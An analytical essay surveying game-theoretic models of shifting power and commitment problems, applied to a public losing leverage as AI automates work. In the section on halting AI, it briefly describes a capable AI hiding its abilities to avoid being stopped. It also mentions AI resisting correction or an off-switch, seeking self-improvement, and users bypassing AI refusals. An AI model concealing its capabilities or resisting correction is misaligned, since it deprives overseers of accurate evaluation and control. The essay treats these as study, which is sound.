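Acemoglu and Robinson briefly defend the assumption of permanence. They write that coups happen, but that once people have the vote and have formed parties, it becomes relatively hard for any group to shut the rest out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that parties and trade unions invest in the new system and would lose that investment if it fell, so citizens have a reason to fight for it. Citizens also have more control over the army than before. The Academy notes that all 27 countries that one dataset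 counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020.

That comparison uses only the first and last years, so it would miss a collapse in between, such as Germany's in 1933. The Academy's reasons also explain why democracies last while citizens can still resist. Unions can defend the vote by striking as long as someone needs their members' work, and control over soldiers helps as long as governments need soldiers. Neither reason applies to a public that has lost both kinds of leverage.

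### Elites that take the vote back

Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) drops the assumption that the vote is permanent. In this model, the rich can stage a coup, which always succeeds if enough of them join. A coup disrupts the economy and destroys part of everyone's income for that year. Coups and revolutions both destroy less income in a recession, because people have less to lose.

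In a democracy, the poor can also face a commitment problem. During a recession the rich may be able to seize power, and the poor would like to prevent a coup by promising them low taxes. But once the recession ends, so does the threat, and the poor majority will want to raise taxes again. The rich may therefore seize power while they can. A coup is as wasteful as a revolution, and the rich choose it for much the same reason, which is that they cannot rely on the other side to keep its promises.

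In more unequal countries, poor voters want higher taxes and the rich gain more from a coup. Very unequal countries may therefore alternate between democracy and elite rule. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast Britain, which extended the vote in steps from 1832 to 1928 without going back, with Argentina, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1912. Coups ended Argentine democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and it returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

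Argentina's democracy came back each time, and in the model the poor win back the vote by threatening another revolution. The prospect of that threat also makes a coup less attractive. In the earlier example, democracy is worth 40 to a rich person. Being back in power in a quiet year is worth 50.5 if q is 0.1, because the elite will have to grant the vote again at the next unrest, and 60 if there will never be more unrest. The gain from a coup therefore nearly doubles, from 10.5 to 20, when the public is no longer a threat.

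The disruption caused by a coup does little to deter the rich when they have that much to gain. Even if a coup wiped out a rich person's income for a year, the gains would make up for the loss within three years. The risk of failure could deter the rich more, but only if someone were able to defeat them. If a failed coup cost them everything and a successful one still cost them a year's income, they would need about a 74% chance of success for a coup to be worthwhile.

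### Elites that keep the vote and win anyway

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a third model by Acemoglu and Robinson, published in 2008, which separates two kinds of political power. *De jure* power comes from formal institutions, such as the right to vote. *De facto* power comes from whatever else a group can use to get its way. When the formal rules turn against an elite, it has a reason to invest more in *de facto* power, which may make a coup unnecessary.

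In this model the elite and the citizens compete for power every year, and democracy gives the citizens an advantage but does not guarantee that they win. Whoever wins chooses this year's economic institutions and next year's political ones. Democracy can last indefinitely while its economic policies favour a small minority, a result that Acemoglu and Robinson call *captured democracy*.

Their example is the American South after the Civil War. Slavery had ended and formerly enslaved men had won the vote, but the South kept its large plantations and its cheap, unskilled, repressed labour. Landowners had few competitors for workers, and laws made it hard for workers to leave. Violence and intimidation also did much to keep labour repressed. Southern states took the vote away from many Black citizens, so the case is only partly an example of people keeping a right that had become useless.

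Planters in the South still depended on Black workers, but the workers had little bargaining power because they couldn't easily refuse the work or go elsewhere. Leverage therefore requires some freedom to withhold what the other side needs, and a public could lose that freedom well before machines replace its work.

### Can a division of power enforce itself?

Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, criticises "window-of-opportunity" models because they explain why a ruler would hand power to an institution but assume that the institution is strong enough to stop the ruler from taking it back. Luo asks when a division of power can last without that assumed protection.

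In Luo's model, a ruler shares out an income each year, and an opposition sometimes gets a chance to fight. These chances are rarer when the ruler is stronger. At other times, the ruler may get a chance to grab more power, up to a physical limit set by factors like military technology and geography. If that limit is neither very high nor very low, the two sides can agree on a level of power that the ruler will not exceed. The ruler keeps to it because the opposition would otherwise fight.

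Such agreements are fragile even then. Several lines may be possible, and if each side suspects the other of planning to break the agreement, that suspicion can cause the conflict. When the physical limit is so high that a ruler could become almost certain to win any fight, no agreement can hold. This case is the closest to that of a public whose threat disappears for good.

The public could defend the institution later if it had some means of force, but Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, explains why rulers may refuse to grant it. In the older models, reform only makes the ruler's promises more believable. In practice, sharing power also strengthens the opposition, which then can't credibly promise not to use its new strength against the ruler. A ruler may therefore prefer to risk a revolt now. Rulers may resist most strongly the reforms that the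 public could still defend after its current threat to them had passed.

### Commitments other than the vote

The vote is one of several ways to make a concession last. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the separation of powers in the American constitution, and to social security, which in most countries is harder to cut than other benefits. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism survives its crises, adds constitutional social rights and *automatic stabilizers*, payments such as unemployment benefit that rise in a slump without a new decision. It calls the whole welfare state "a commitment technology".

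This reading of the German case differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which workers could rely on their benefits because their threat kept recurring. If the welfare state is itself a commitment, it should outlast the threat. A public losing its leverage should distrust any benefit its rulers can still repeal if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, but it could rely on a welfare state if the other reading is correct.

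The rich could also hand over property. In the example, each rich person would have to give up a quarter of their capital to leave the poor as well off as a revolution would, which would cost the rich less than giving the poor the vote. The 2000 model doesn't include this option, but Acemoglu and Robinson discuss South Korea and Taiwan, which redistributed about half and a quarter of their farmland, respectively, around 1950 in response to the threat of communist revolution. Both countries became fairly equal, and neither democratized until much later.

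In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that land reform and better schooling can also help democracy survive, because they reduce the taxes that poor voters will want later and so give the rich less reason for a coup. But the rich may see the reform coming and stage a coup before it happens. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

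### What the models leave out

Revolutions in the 2000 model always succeed and the elite cannot fight back, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls a strong assumption. In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson let the elite repress the public, which it does when it would lose less from repression than from giving up power. A public can then lose its leverage even if its own strength doesn't change, because repression becomes less damaging to the elite.

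In the models, the poor also act as one person. In reality, each of them might prefer to stay at home and let others take the risk, which is the *free-rider problem*. Acemoglu and Robinson set it aside by assuming that the revolutionaries can deny a share of the captured property to anyone who did not take part. They acknowledge that people might also stay at home because they expect everyone else to, but they ignore that possibility. The 2001 model also assumes that people who join a revolution gain something by joining.

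That assumption fits a revolution that seizes land, because the new owners can decide who gets a plot. It fits the general strike in the invented country much less well, because workers who stayed on the job would gain as much from the new constitution as those who walked out.

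## Reasons a declining party may rationally hold back

Even a declining party that could act as a unified group may do better by waiting. Declining states rarely start wars to stop their decline, and theorists have found several explanations in which holding back is rational.

### Giving way one slice at a time

Land feeds and equips armies, so a state that gives up territory will be weaker in later negotiations. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, asked whether the fear of further demands would make states fight over the first one. In his model, one state proposes a division of the territory each period, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory each side held in the previous period. Fearon found that war never occurs as long as a small change in territory causes only a small change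 in the odds.

A state that gives up a piece of land keeps the rest in peace for a time, but is somewhat weaker afterward. If the piece is small enough, this is no worse than fighting a war. The state making the demands would also rather take small pieces than fight, so it asks for no more than the other will accept.

Suppose each side holds half of the territory and its chance of winning a war equals its share. The discount factor is 0.9, and a war would cost the declining party as much as the whole territory yields in one period. By Fearon's formula, the declining party gives up 1% of the whole territory each period, so after forty periods it holds a tenth of it. A war is then worth nothing to the declining party, so it won't fight to keep that tenth either.

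At the start, this gradual decline is worth 4 to the declining party, the same as fighting immediately. The party would not have gained by going to war at any point. Its members in the forty-first period have almost nothing, but this hardly affects the value calculated at the start, because discounting reduces income that far off to about 1.5% of its value.

The demands can also stop before the declining party loses everything. If losing 10% of the territory lowers its chance of winning a war by only five percentage points, the party in this example ends up with 30% of the territory and a 40% chance of winning. It would rather fight than give up more, so the demands end there. If strength falls faster than territory, each loss makes the next one larger, and the declining party loses everything or nearly everything.

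Fearon suggested that political parties and ethnic groups might face the same problem when they bargain over shares of power. For a public facing automation, the work that only people can do would take the place of territory. Employers automate one task or occupation at a time, and no single step is worth a general strike. The losses might stop if workers' leverage fell more slowly than employment, for example because the last human jobs were in power stations and ports, where a few people can halt a lot of other work. If employers could use machines to cover for strikers, leverage would fall faster than employment.

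Fearon's result fails when a small concession shifts power sharply. He imagines two states separated by a river. Each can defend its own bank but can't defend itself once the enemy has crossed, so it may fight over a strip of land worth little in itself. War can also occur when the sides can't divide the prize finely enough. In Fearon's version, very patient states may fight over a jump in power of any size, but this depends on the assumption Powell criticised, that war has a one-off cost. If war instead permanently destroys 20% of the income, fighting is certain only when the jump exceeds the earlier threshold of about 25 points. A public might face a jump that large if its government could replace human soldiers and police with machines all at once.

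### Small steps that add up

Krainin found that slow shifts can also cause war, and adds that the war may come only after a delay. Extending the worked example of war shows how small steps add up. In the original example, the rising party's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.7 in one period, and the declining party gets 5.6 by fighting now and at most 4.96 by waiting. In the extension, the chance instead rises by 0.15 a period for four periods, to 0.9.

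No single step is large enough to cause a war. But over the first four periods the declining party can receive at most all of the income, worth 3.44 today. After that it can count only on what the rising party could not take by force, worth another 1.84 today. The total of 5.28 is less than the 5.6 it would get from fighting, so it fights at once. If the same rise took five periods, waiting could be worth 5.75, and the two sides could stay at peace.

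The apparent contradiction with Fearon arises because the two models differ in what makes power shift. In Krainin's model, power shifts regardless of what the two sides agree to, whereas in Fearon's it shifts only when the declining party gives something up, so the rising party can keep each demand small enough to be acceptable.

Automation may or may not allow a public to hold back safely. If employers needed the consent of unions or regulators for each step, the public could concede a little at a time and still refuse the next step. If AI kept improving regardless of what the public allowed, refusing one step would not stop its loss of leverage, and a public that judged each loss separately could miss the point at which it should have acted.

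### Bargaining over power itself

The rising party could also give up some of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, modelled two states that divide both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war, such as weapons. In this model the states never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

In the worked example, the rising party could give up enough weapons to hold its future chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.7. The declining party could then get up to 5.68 by waiting, slightly more than by fighting. The rising party would give up a quarter of its expected gain in strength but would still get 4.32, compared with 2.4 from a war.

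Chadefaux gives several historical examples. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that worried Britain, and in 1922 it agreed with Britain, Japan, France and Italy to limit their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, so that Germany's economy could grow without leaving it free to rearm. In an older case, Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, and Austria received Polish land as compensation in the partition of 1772. The rising and declining powers avoided a war with each other at Poland's expense.

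Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may never start building weapons. This would help explain why wars over shifting power are rare. The claim is also hard to test, since weapons that nobody built or negotiated over leave little evidence.

He identifies several obstacles to these bargains. The most basic is that many sources of power are also sources of income. China, for instance, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. When the same asset provides both power and income, Fearon's peaceful result can fail if one side is less patient than the other. A rising party that cares little about the future won't make a large sacrifice now, and a patient declining party may fight to protect its future.

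A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and Chadefaux shows in a simple three-state model that this can be enough to cause war. Disarmament may also meet resistance at home. In 1930 someone tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a further naval agreement that many on the right and in the army considered treason. Even if a government signs an agreement and survives the opposition to it, its successor may not keep to the terms.

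These obstacles look serious for AI. Machines that do people's work produce both income and power. A government that held back AI to reassure its citizens would also fall behind rival countries. It could more easily bargain over who owns or commands the machines, because it could concede either without having fewer of them.

### Growth that the other side can see

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises a 2014 argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause war almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities, not from uneven economic growth. The Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American economy in the 1980s, but neither country tried to become a great military power, and the United States did not treat them as threats.

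A state may need years to build a powerful new weapon. If a stronger rival can see the work, the rival can attack before the weapon is ready. The weaker state knows this, so it doesn't start. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether the other side is trying to change the balance of power.

In the worked example, suppose the rising party makes the demands and can choose whether to grow stronger. If it stays at 0.3, it gets 4.4. If it visibly starts to grow, the declining party attacks and leaves it with 2.4. If it could grow without arousing suspicion, it would get about 7.3. Growing in secret therefore has a higher expected payoff than staying at 0.3 if the risk of discovery is below about 59%, assuming that growing does not itself reduce the payoff.

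Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which they attribute to uncertainty about whether Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. In comments below Kocher's article, readers raised two opposite objections. One wrote that American leaders had been told that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Another cited David Lake, a political scientist, who held that nearly everyone, including everyone in the administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing them. The second objection is weaker than it first seems, because officials could hardly have been so sure of something false if they had been able to see everything Iraq was doing.

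A public can deter automation in this way only if the companies or officials investing in it expect a damaging response. Even if people can see a data centre being built, investors will not be deterred unless they believe those people will strike. Unlike a weapons programme, automation can also be profitable even if it brings its owners no political power. To stop it, the threatened harm would have to outweigh the combined value of the profits and any power gained.

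### Waiting while the danger is uncertain

In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote himself a note about stockpiling atomic bombs and using them to "drop one on Stalin". Only the United States had the bomb, and Truman knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one. He did nothing to stop it, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe (2012) argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that American leaders held back partly because they expected the Soviets to take much longer. Other accounts emphasise that the United States was unprepared for another war or had moral qualms about starting one.

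In Bas and Coe's model, the shift in power arrives each period only with some probability. In the worked example, this gives the declining party a reason to wait if the chance of a shift next period is below about 41%, because it can collect concessions from a still-weak rival until the shift comes. The limit falls to about 15% if the declining party expects the rising party to keep all of the later surplus.

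A declining party can be right to wait in each period and still end up badly off. Suppose the chance of the shift is 10% in the first period and rises by ten points each period. With the 41% limit, the declining party should wait through the first four periods and attack in the fifth, but there is a 70% chance that the shift will come before then. Bas and Coe describe this as the rising side getting lucky, and note that the side that waited may regret it.

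The rising side can reduce its risk of being attacked by hiding its progress. A rival that could watch every step could wait until the last moment to attack, but one that can only guess may never think the danger close enough to justify a war. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro, who are concerned with secrecy about whether a programme exists. In Bas and Coe's model, the rival knows that the programme exists but not how close it is to success.

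The model also includes a reason to act early. If both sides may acquire the new weapon at different times, each may later have a motive to attack the other. A side that expects war anyway gains less from keeping the peace now.

A public may be unsure whether AI will reduce its leverage at all, as well as when. In the worked example, suppose power either shifts to 0.7 next period or never shifts. A declining party that expects to receive all of the later surplus should act only if it thinks the shift is at least 78% likely. If it expects the rising party to keep the surplus, the threshold falls to 15%. Doubt therefore justifies waiting mainly when the declining party expects decent terms even after losing its leverage.

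AI companies usually know more than the public about what their systems can do, and they might gain by making the danger look distant. But they also need investors, which gives them a reason to make progress look faster than it is.

### What waiting brings and fighting costs

The public may also benefit from automation while its leverage lasts, through cheaper goods, better medicine or shorter hours. The basic model leaves this out by holding income constant until somebody fights. Suppose that peace would raise all income by 16% from the next period on, and that fighting would forfeit this growth. In the worked example, waiting would then be as good as fighting for the declining party, provided that it received everything above what the rising party could take by force. If the rising party kept the whole surplus, income would have to more than double for waiting to be as good as fighting.

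Growth alone is therefore a weak reason to wait. A public must also expect to share in the later income, and its loss of leverage makes that doubtful.

A declining party may also hold back because it expects a long fight. Lee (2006) argues in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* that whether a declining state goes to war depends largely on its military strategy. A state with a strategy of manoeuvre is likely to attack, while one that would have to wear its enemy down lets the shift pass peacefully. Lee compares this explanation with three others across twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945.

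In the worked example, with the same shift from 0.3 to 0.7, the declining party could do better by waiting if fighting destroyed more than about 25% of the income instead of 20%. Similarly, a general strike might be worth calling if it could win in a week, but strikers might lose more than they could hope to gain if it lasted a year.

### When victory can be undone

Unlike the winner in the war model, a public that wins new rights has no guarantee of keeping them. A revolt in one country does not stop companies and governments elsewhere from improving AI, and the technology may arrive from abroad a few years later. A government that no longer needs its people could then take those rights back, even if the revolt had brought it to power.

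An invented illustration, which is not a result from Powell or Fearon, shows how much this matters. The 5.6 that the declining party gets by fighting is worth the same as 0.56 every period. Suppose that in each later period there is a chance *r* that someone undoes its gains for good. From then on it gets 0.44 a period, as if it had waited. The value of acting is then

V = 0.56 + 0.9[(1 − r)V + 4.4r],

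where 4.4 is the value of receiving 0.44 in every period. Solving for V gives

V = (0.56 + 3.96r)/(0.1 + 0.9r).

Acting is worth 5.6 with no risk of reversal, 5.23 with a 5% risk per period, and 5.03 with a 10% risk. Waiting is worth up to 4.96, so acting stops being worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 13% per period. At that rate, the gains would last about eight periods on average.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. The calculation above assumes that fighting yields a steady 0.56 a period, but in the original example the declining party either wins 0.8 a period or loses everything. If defeat is permanent and only victory can be undone, the party can tolerate much less risk.

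| What happens after acting or waiting | Highest chance of reversal per period at which acting is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Reversal leaves the party with 0.44 a period | 13% |
| The same, but only a victory can be undone | 4% |
| Reversal leaves the party with nothing | 1.4% |
| The rising party keeps all of the later surplus, so reversal leaves 0.24 a period and waiting is worth 3.16 | 36% |

In the last row, the party can expect so little from waiting that even short-lived gains are worth fighting for. In the row above, the party's opponents would punish it as well as take back its gains. A public that faces automation could be in either position, depending on how its rulers would treat it later and whether they would treat it worse for having revolted.

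In the basic model, the case for preventive action looks strongest when a public will soon have no leverage at all, because it then has little reason to trust promises. But such a public may also be unable to defend a new constitution, which weakens the case for acting most in this situation. It has more reason to act if someone else will keep enforcing the result, or if its opponents can't easily take back the gains.

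### Holding back by mistake

A party that waits and loses its power has not necessarily made a mistake. Waiting may have been its best choice if it had good reason to expect that the shift would be slow, that the terms afterwards would be tolerable, or that anything it won by acting would soon be reversed. Waiting would be a mistake if the information it had favored acting. A public would make this mistake if, for example, it accepted a promise that nobody could enforce, or assumed it could always strike later when the machines that would make striking useless were already running.

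People can also err by reading too much into earlier experience. Those who have seen a series of small losses stop may expect later losses to stop too. That is reasonable if the losses depend on their consent, as in Fearon's model. If power is shifting regardless of their consent, as in Krainin's, the earlier pauses are little evidence that later losses will stop.

Three further causes can keep a declining party from acting even when it would gain by doing so. Free-riding can mean that nobody acts because each person leaves it to the others. Short time horizons can also prevent action, and in the worked example the declining party would not fight if its discount factor were below about 0.79. Finally, people who notice their loss of leverage only when they try to use it will have missed their chance to act without ever deciding to wait.

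## Models in which AI shifts the power

Powell and Fearon modelled armies, and Acemoglu and Robinson modelled crowds. Mohseni presents a model in which the rising party is AI or the people who control it, and asks when everyone else will be better off than they were before AI.

### Two sources of leverage

The two sides divide a fixed amount of resources. AI makes those resources more productive in people's hands, so people need a smaller share to live as well as before. If resources become three times as productive, people need only a third of their earlier share.

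A rising party that cares nothing for people may still leave them that much, for either of two reasons. It may depend on what they supply. If its output would fall to 40% of the full level without them, its dependence is 60%. Or people may be able to do damage if bargaining breaks down, which Mohseni also measures as a share of the rising party's full output. People can end up better off than before AI only if

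dependence + damage > the share of resources they need.

When people need a third of output, a 60% dependence on them is more than enough. If dependence drops to 20%, they must also be able to threaten about 13% of output. If it drops to zero, they must be able to threaten more than a third.

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. The owners of a highly capable system that could not run without people would still have a reason to pay those people. But capability affects how serious a threat is. Losing 40 units to sabotage matters much more to a party that produces 100 than to one that produces 1,000.

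People may get a poor deal even when they have enough leverage for a good one. A rising party that can bargain hard will pay them only what keeps them working or what they would get from a breakdown, whichever is more. In Mohseni's example, the rising party's independence and bargaining power grow together. People fall below their pre-AI level when the rising party could still produce only about 34% of its output without them, although the condition above holds until that figure reaches about 67%.

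### When people would halt the transition

Mohseni then adds a second period. After the first, people can either halt the transition and keep their present terms, or let AI advance and bargain again. They halt if they expect worse terms later. If they would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level.

In one numerical example, the model's formula gives people about 62% of the resources in the first period. By the second, resources are more than three times as productive, so people would be just as well off with about 19%. The rising party, now fifty times as capable, could keep the rest. If people got slightly more than 19%, both sides would gain from going ahead. But once the rising party no longer needs people, it may leave them with as little as a fifth of what they had before AI. In 65% of the second-period situations that Mohseni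 checked, people halt, which leaves both sides worse off.

A binding promise of a little over 19% would make halting unnecessary. More generally, if the rising party can commit to a later share, people halt only when no later division would leave one side better off than halting and the other at least as well off.

Some goodwill from the rising party can make wasteful halts more common. Mohseni measures this goodwill by the weight the party puts on people's welfare, from 0 for none to 1 for caring about nothing else. In the example, a weight of 0.8 raises the proportion of wasteful halts from 65% to 86%, because people get such good terms in the first period that they have more to lose. The halts disappear only at a weight of about 0.995.

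Halting is much easier in this model than striking is in the invented country. It always works, destroys nothing people already have, and preserves the first-period terms. The model therefore shows when a united public would want to halt, but it leaves out free-riding and foreign competitors, which might prevent the public from halting.

People also have to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable system does better by hiding its ability, whatever its intentions, as long as hiding has few drawbacks and such systems are not too common. Tests then reveal little just when people need them. A company that expected regulators to shut it down at a known threshold would have a similar reason to hide its progress. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

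### Workers and chip makers

Suppose the owner of a data centre earns 100 a day with a maintenance crew and nothing without one. Two equally good crews are available, and each could earn 10 a day elsewhere. If one asks for 50, the other can offer to work for 49, and they undercut each other until the pay falls to 10. Neither crew ends up with more than it could earn elsewhere, even though the owner needs one of them.

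Mohseni proves in general that if the rising party can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the rising party needs the input. If the two crews formed a union, the owner would have nobody else to turn to, and an even split of the surplus of 90 would bring the price to 55. The only maker of an essential chip has the same advantage without organizing anyone.

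The result assumes that one group can supply everything the buyer needs. If the data centre needed both crews, neither could replace the other, and each could hold out for more. In Mohseni's model, competition among AI systems also raises people's share to the full value of what people add. But that value disappears as AI systems stop depending on people, and copies of one system, or systems run by one company, may bargain as a single buyer.

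Mohseni compares ordinary people with those who control chips and data centres by calculating a case in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its pre-AI level, even without goodwill from the rising party, until the AI could produce 92% of its output on its own. Everyone else needs the rising party to put a weight of 0.81 on their welfare when the AI could produce half of its output on its own, and 0.96 when it could produce 90%.

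These figures depend heavily on the assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more from a breakdown. If both values were the same for the majority as for the elite, the majority would need no goodwill at the halfway point. Competition among workers is a reason to expect the majority to have less bargaining power, but we cannot infer from it how much less.

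A guaranteed income would also help people who are easy to replace. If each crew received 30 a day without working, neither would take the job for less than 30. But somebody has to keep paying that income. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that once AI and robots ended the mutual dependence between classes, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. The essay is about an unlikely catastrophe and does not formally model why elites who control AI would prefer one policy to another.

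Carvalho also describes AI companies cutting countries off from critical systems, in "the equivalent of national strikes". The power to stop an economy would then have passed from workers to the owners of the AI that replaced them. Each company would have less of this power if its customers could easily switch to a competitor, as is also true of the crews.

Governments might keep leverage over AI by controlling chips, but the public would share that leverage only if it could still control its government.

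### What Mohseni assumes

People's loss of leverage is an assumption of Mohseni's model. The model assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people and bargains harder, the damage people can do shrinks relative to AI's output, and people lose more from a breakdown. AI may continue to depend on people if new work for them keeps appearing.

Mohseni also concludes that, once dependence and threats are gone, people need the rising party to care about them almost perfectly. In the model, if people need a third of the resources, the rising party must give their welfare a weight of at least 0.35 at a capability of 1, 0.98 at 100 and 0.998 at 1,000. The exact numbers depend on how one measures each side's welfare. The increase in the required weight depends on *insatiable goals*, meaning that the value of extra resources to the rising party grows without limit relative to their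 value to people.

Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of settings. About 42% required a weight of 0.9 or more if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and none did if it stayed fixed. These proportions depend on the settings Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether the value grows. Among human rulers, the assumption that it grows may fit a government in an arms race, which can always use more energy and machines, better than an owner who wants a comfortable life and can have enough.

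### Reasons why people might still do well

Noah Smith's argument that people could keep well-paid work rests on *comparative advantage*. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate it with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

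AI systems might leave work to people for the same reason, if computer chips were scarce and the systems had more valuable uses for them. People do not need chips to live, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that such trade could last indefinitely. It would break down in Smith's exception, where energy is the scarce resource.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage proves only that people add some value, but they need to add more than it costs to keep them above their old standard of living. They also have to receive that value, and they may not if workers can undercut each other. In the tax example, if a machine could prepare the return for $5, the lawyer would pay the accountant no more than $5. Carvalho adds that people may invest less in learning skills if they expect to compete with AI, so their abilities could decline as the machines improve. Smith's argument is therefore strongest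 while chips stay scarce and expensive and people keep learning.

A second hope is that abundance will make generosity require little sacrifice. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in people's hands, people would need only 1% of them. Mohseni accepts this but notes that a party with no concern for people would still have no reason to give them the 1%. If the party has some concern for people, abundance can make a large difference. In Mohseni's main calculation, if the productivity of people's resources rises as fast as the AI's capability, the level of care they need from the rising party no longer approaches perfect care.

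Competition could still eliminate generosity that takes few resources. In another of Mohseni's results, AI variants that keep more resources spread faster. If generous variants leave 10% of their resources to people and monitors catch half of the selfish variants, the monitors must take more than 20% of the resources of each one they catch to stop selfish variants from spreading. The same reasoning would apply to companies if those that gave less to the public could reinvest more and take over the market.

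Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI that isn't hostile could still harm people by outbidding them for land and energy.

People may also want the ability to correct those in power, and even a party with limited material wants may resist this. A government, for example, could feed its citizens well and still want to abolish elections that might remove it. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the rising party has all the bargaining power. At the upper limit of Mohseni's formula, the rising party must put a weight of about 0.17 on people's welfare to accept a 10% chance of correction, and about 0.67 to accept certain correction. It must therefore care more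 about people to accept more effective oversight.

### Trade as a substitute for trust

Salib and Goldstein think that trade could give both people and AI systems a reason to keep the peace. They begin with a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does best by acting against the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If people and AI systems leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore attacks, whatever it expects the other to do.

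A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner could destroy or take over the courts. But contracts for ordinary goods and services are small enough for courts to enforce. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. This is the reasoning behind the proposal to give AI systems legal rights.

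Their calculation values distant trades as much as immediate ones. They suggest that discounting would generally just require more trades, but this is too optimistic. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the loss per trade is below 0.06%. A party that discounts the future by 10% a year would need about 176 trades a year to stay below that rate, which is plausible in a large economy.

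Even then, a side that expects an attack does best to attack. In the calculation, the rewards for attacking also stay the same over time, whereas a rising party could expect to gain more from attacking later. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to improve themselves, partly because sudden growth could undermine everyone's confidence in the other rights.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives that danger more weight. AI systems may gain abilities suddenly as developers train them with more computing power, or may help build better systems at an accelerating rate. Goldstein relies on Fearon's finding that bargaining can survive gradual shifts in power more easily than sudden ones, and proposes a cap on improvements.

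Some agreements would themselves shift power. An off-switch gives people power over an AI system, while permission to improve itself gives the system more power over people. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even limited permission would shift some power to the system. Under Fearon's model, this seems too pessimistic, because small steps could be acceptable if people could check the effect of each one and refuse the next.

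### How a stronger party could bind itself

Patell and Guest compare several ways in which the United States could reassure its rivals before AI made it overwhelmingly powerful.

The government could *tie its hands* by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by abusing its power, a guaranteed penalty of 120 would stop it. The penalty would not have to reveal whether the government was aggressive or restrained, since either kind would keep the promise.

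*Sunk costs*, which a government pays whatever it does later, work much less well. If it spends 60 today to show goodwill, it can still gain 100 by abusing its power tomorrow. An aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to spend the money, because it hopes to avoid a preventive attack and then exploit its victims. Spending more does not solve this because, in the model, any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one.

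A third approach, a *foreclosure guarantee*, removes the option of abuse. For example, the United States might build AI systems that refuse to help with attacks on other countries, or weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest describe serious difficulties with this approach. Users can often get around an AI system's refusals, a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor, and rivals would have to be sure no secret systems existed.

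Penalties are especially vulnerable to the growing gains from abuse. If the gain rises from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 120 no longer deters abuse. A restrained government may also be replaced by an aggressive one. Suppose a rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from abuse. It will stay at peace only if it puts the chance of such a change at 20% or less.

Patell and Guest suggest an *escrow*, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its commitment. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. The assets would have to be valuable enough to deter a breach, and the United States would have to be unable to recover them by force. An automatic penalty might avoid the need to decide whether to punish a breach. The 2015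 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue relief.

### Binding a government or company to its own public

Unlike a foreign rival, a public may be able to sue, vote, inspect records and pass laws before AI weakens its position. But the rising party may be able to weaken the courts and elections that make those powers useful.

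| Device | Possible domestic form | What must still work later |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | An election pledge or a company charter | Voters, customers or staff can punish a breach |
| Tied hands | A fine that rises with profits | Courts can collect it |
| Escrow | An independent trustee holds shares or chips | The rising party cannot capture the trustee |
| Foreclosure | Police and military AI refuses orders to suppress an elected parliament | Inspectors can check present and future systems |

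Gifts to the public and retraining programmes may be useful, but because the money is already spent, they are poor evidence of how a company will behave once it no longer needs workers. A legal penalty for breaking a promise is better evidence, as long as the company remains weaker than the state. Setting the penalty as a percentage of profits, or requiring the company to forfeit shares, would help the penalty grow with the gains from breaking the promise. Giving the public shares outright would also provide income that grows with the company, whether or not it breaks its promise.

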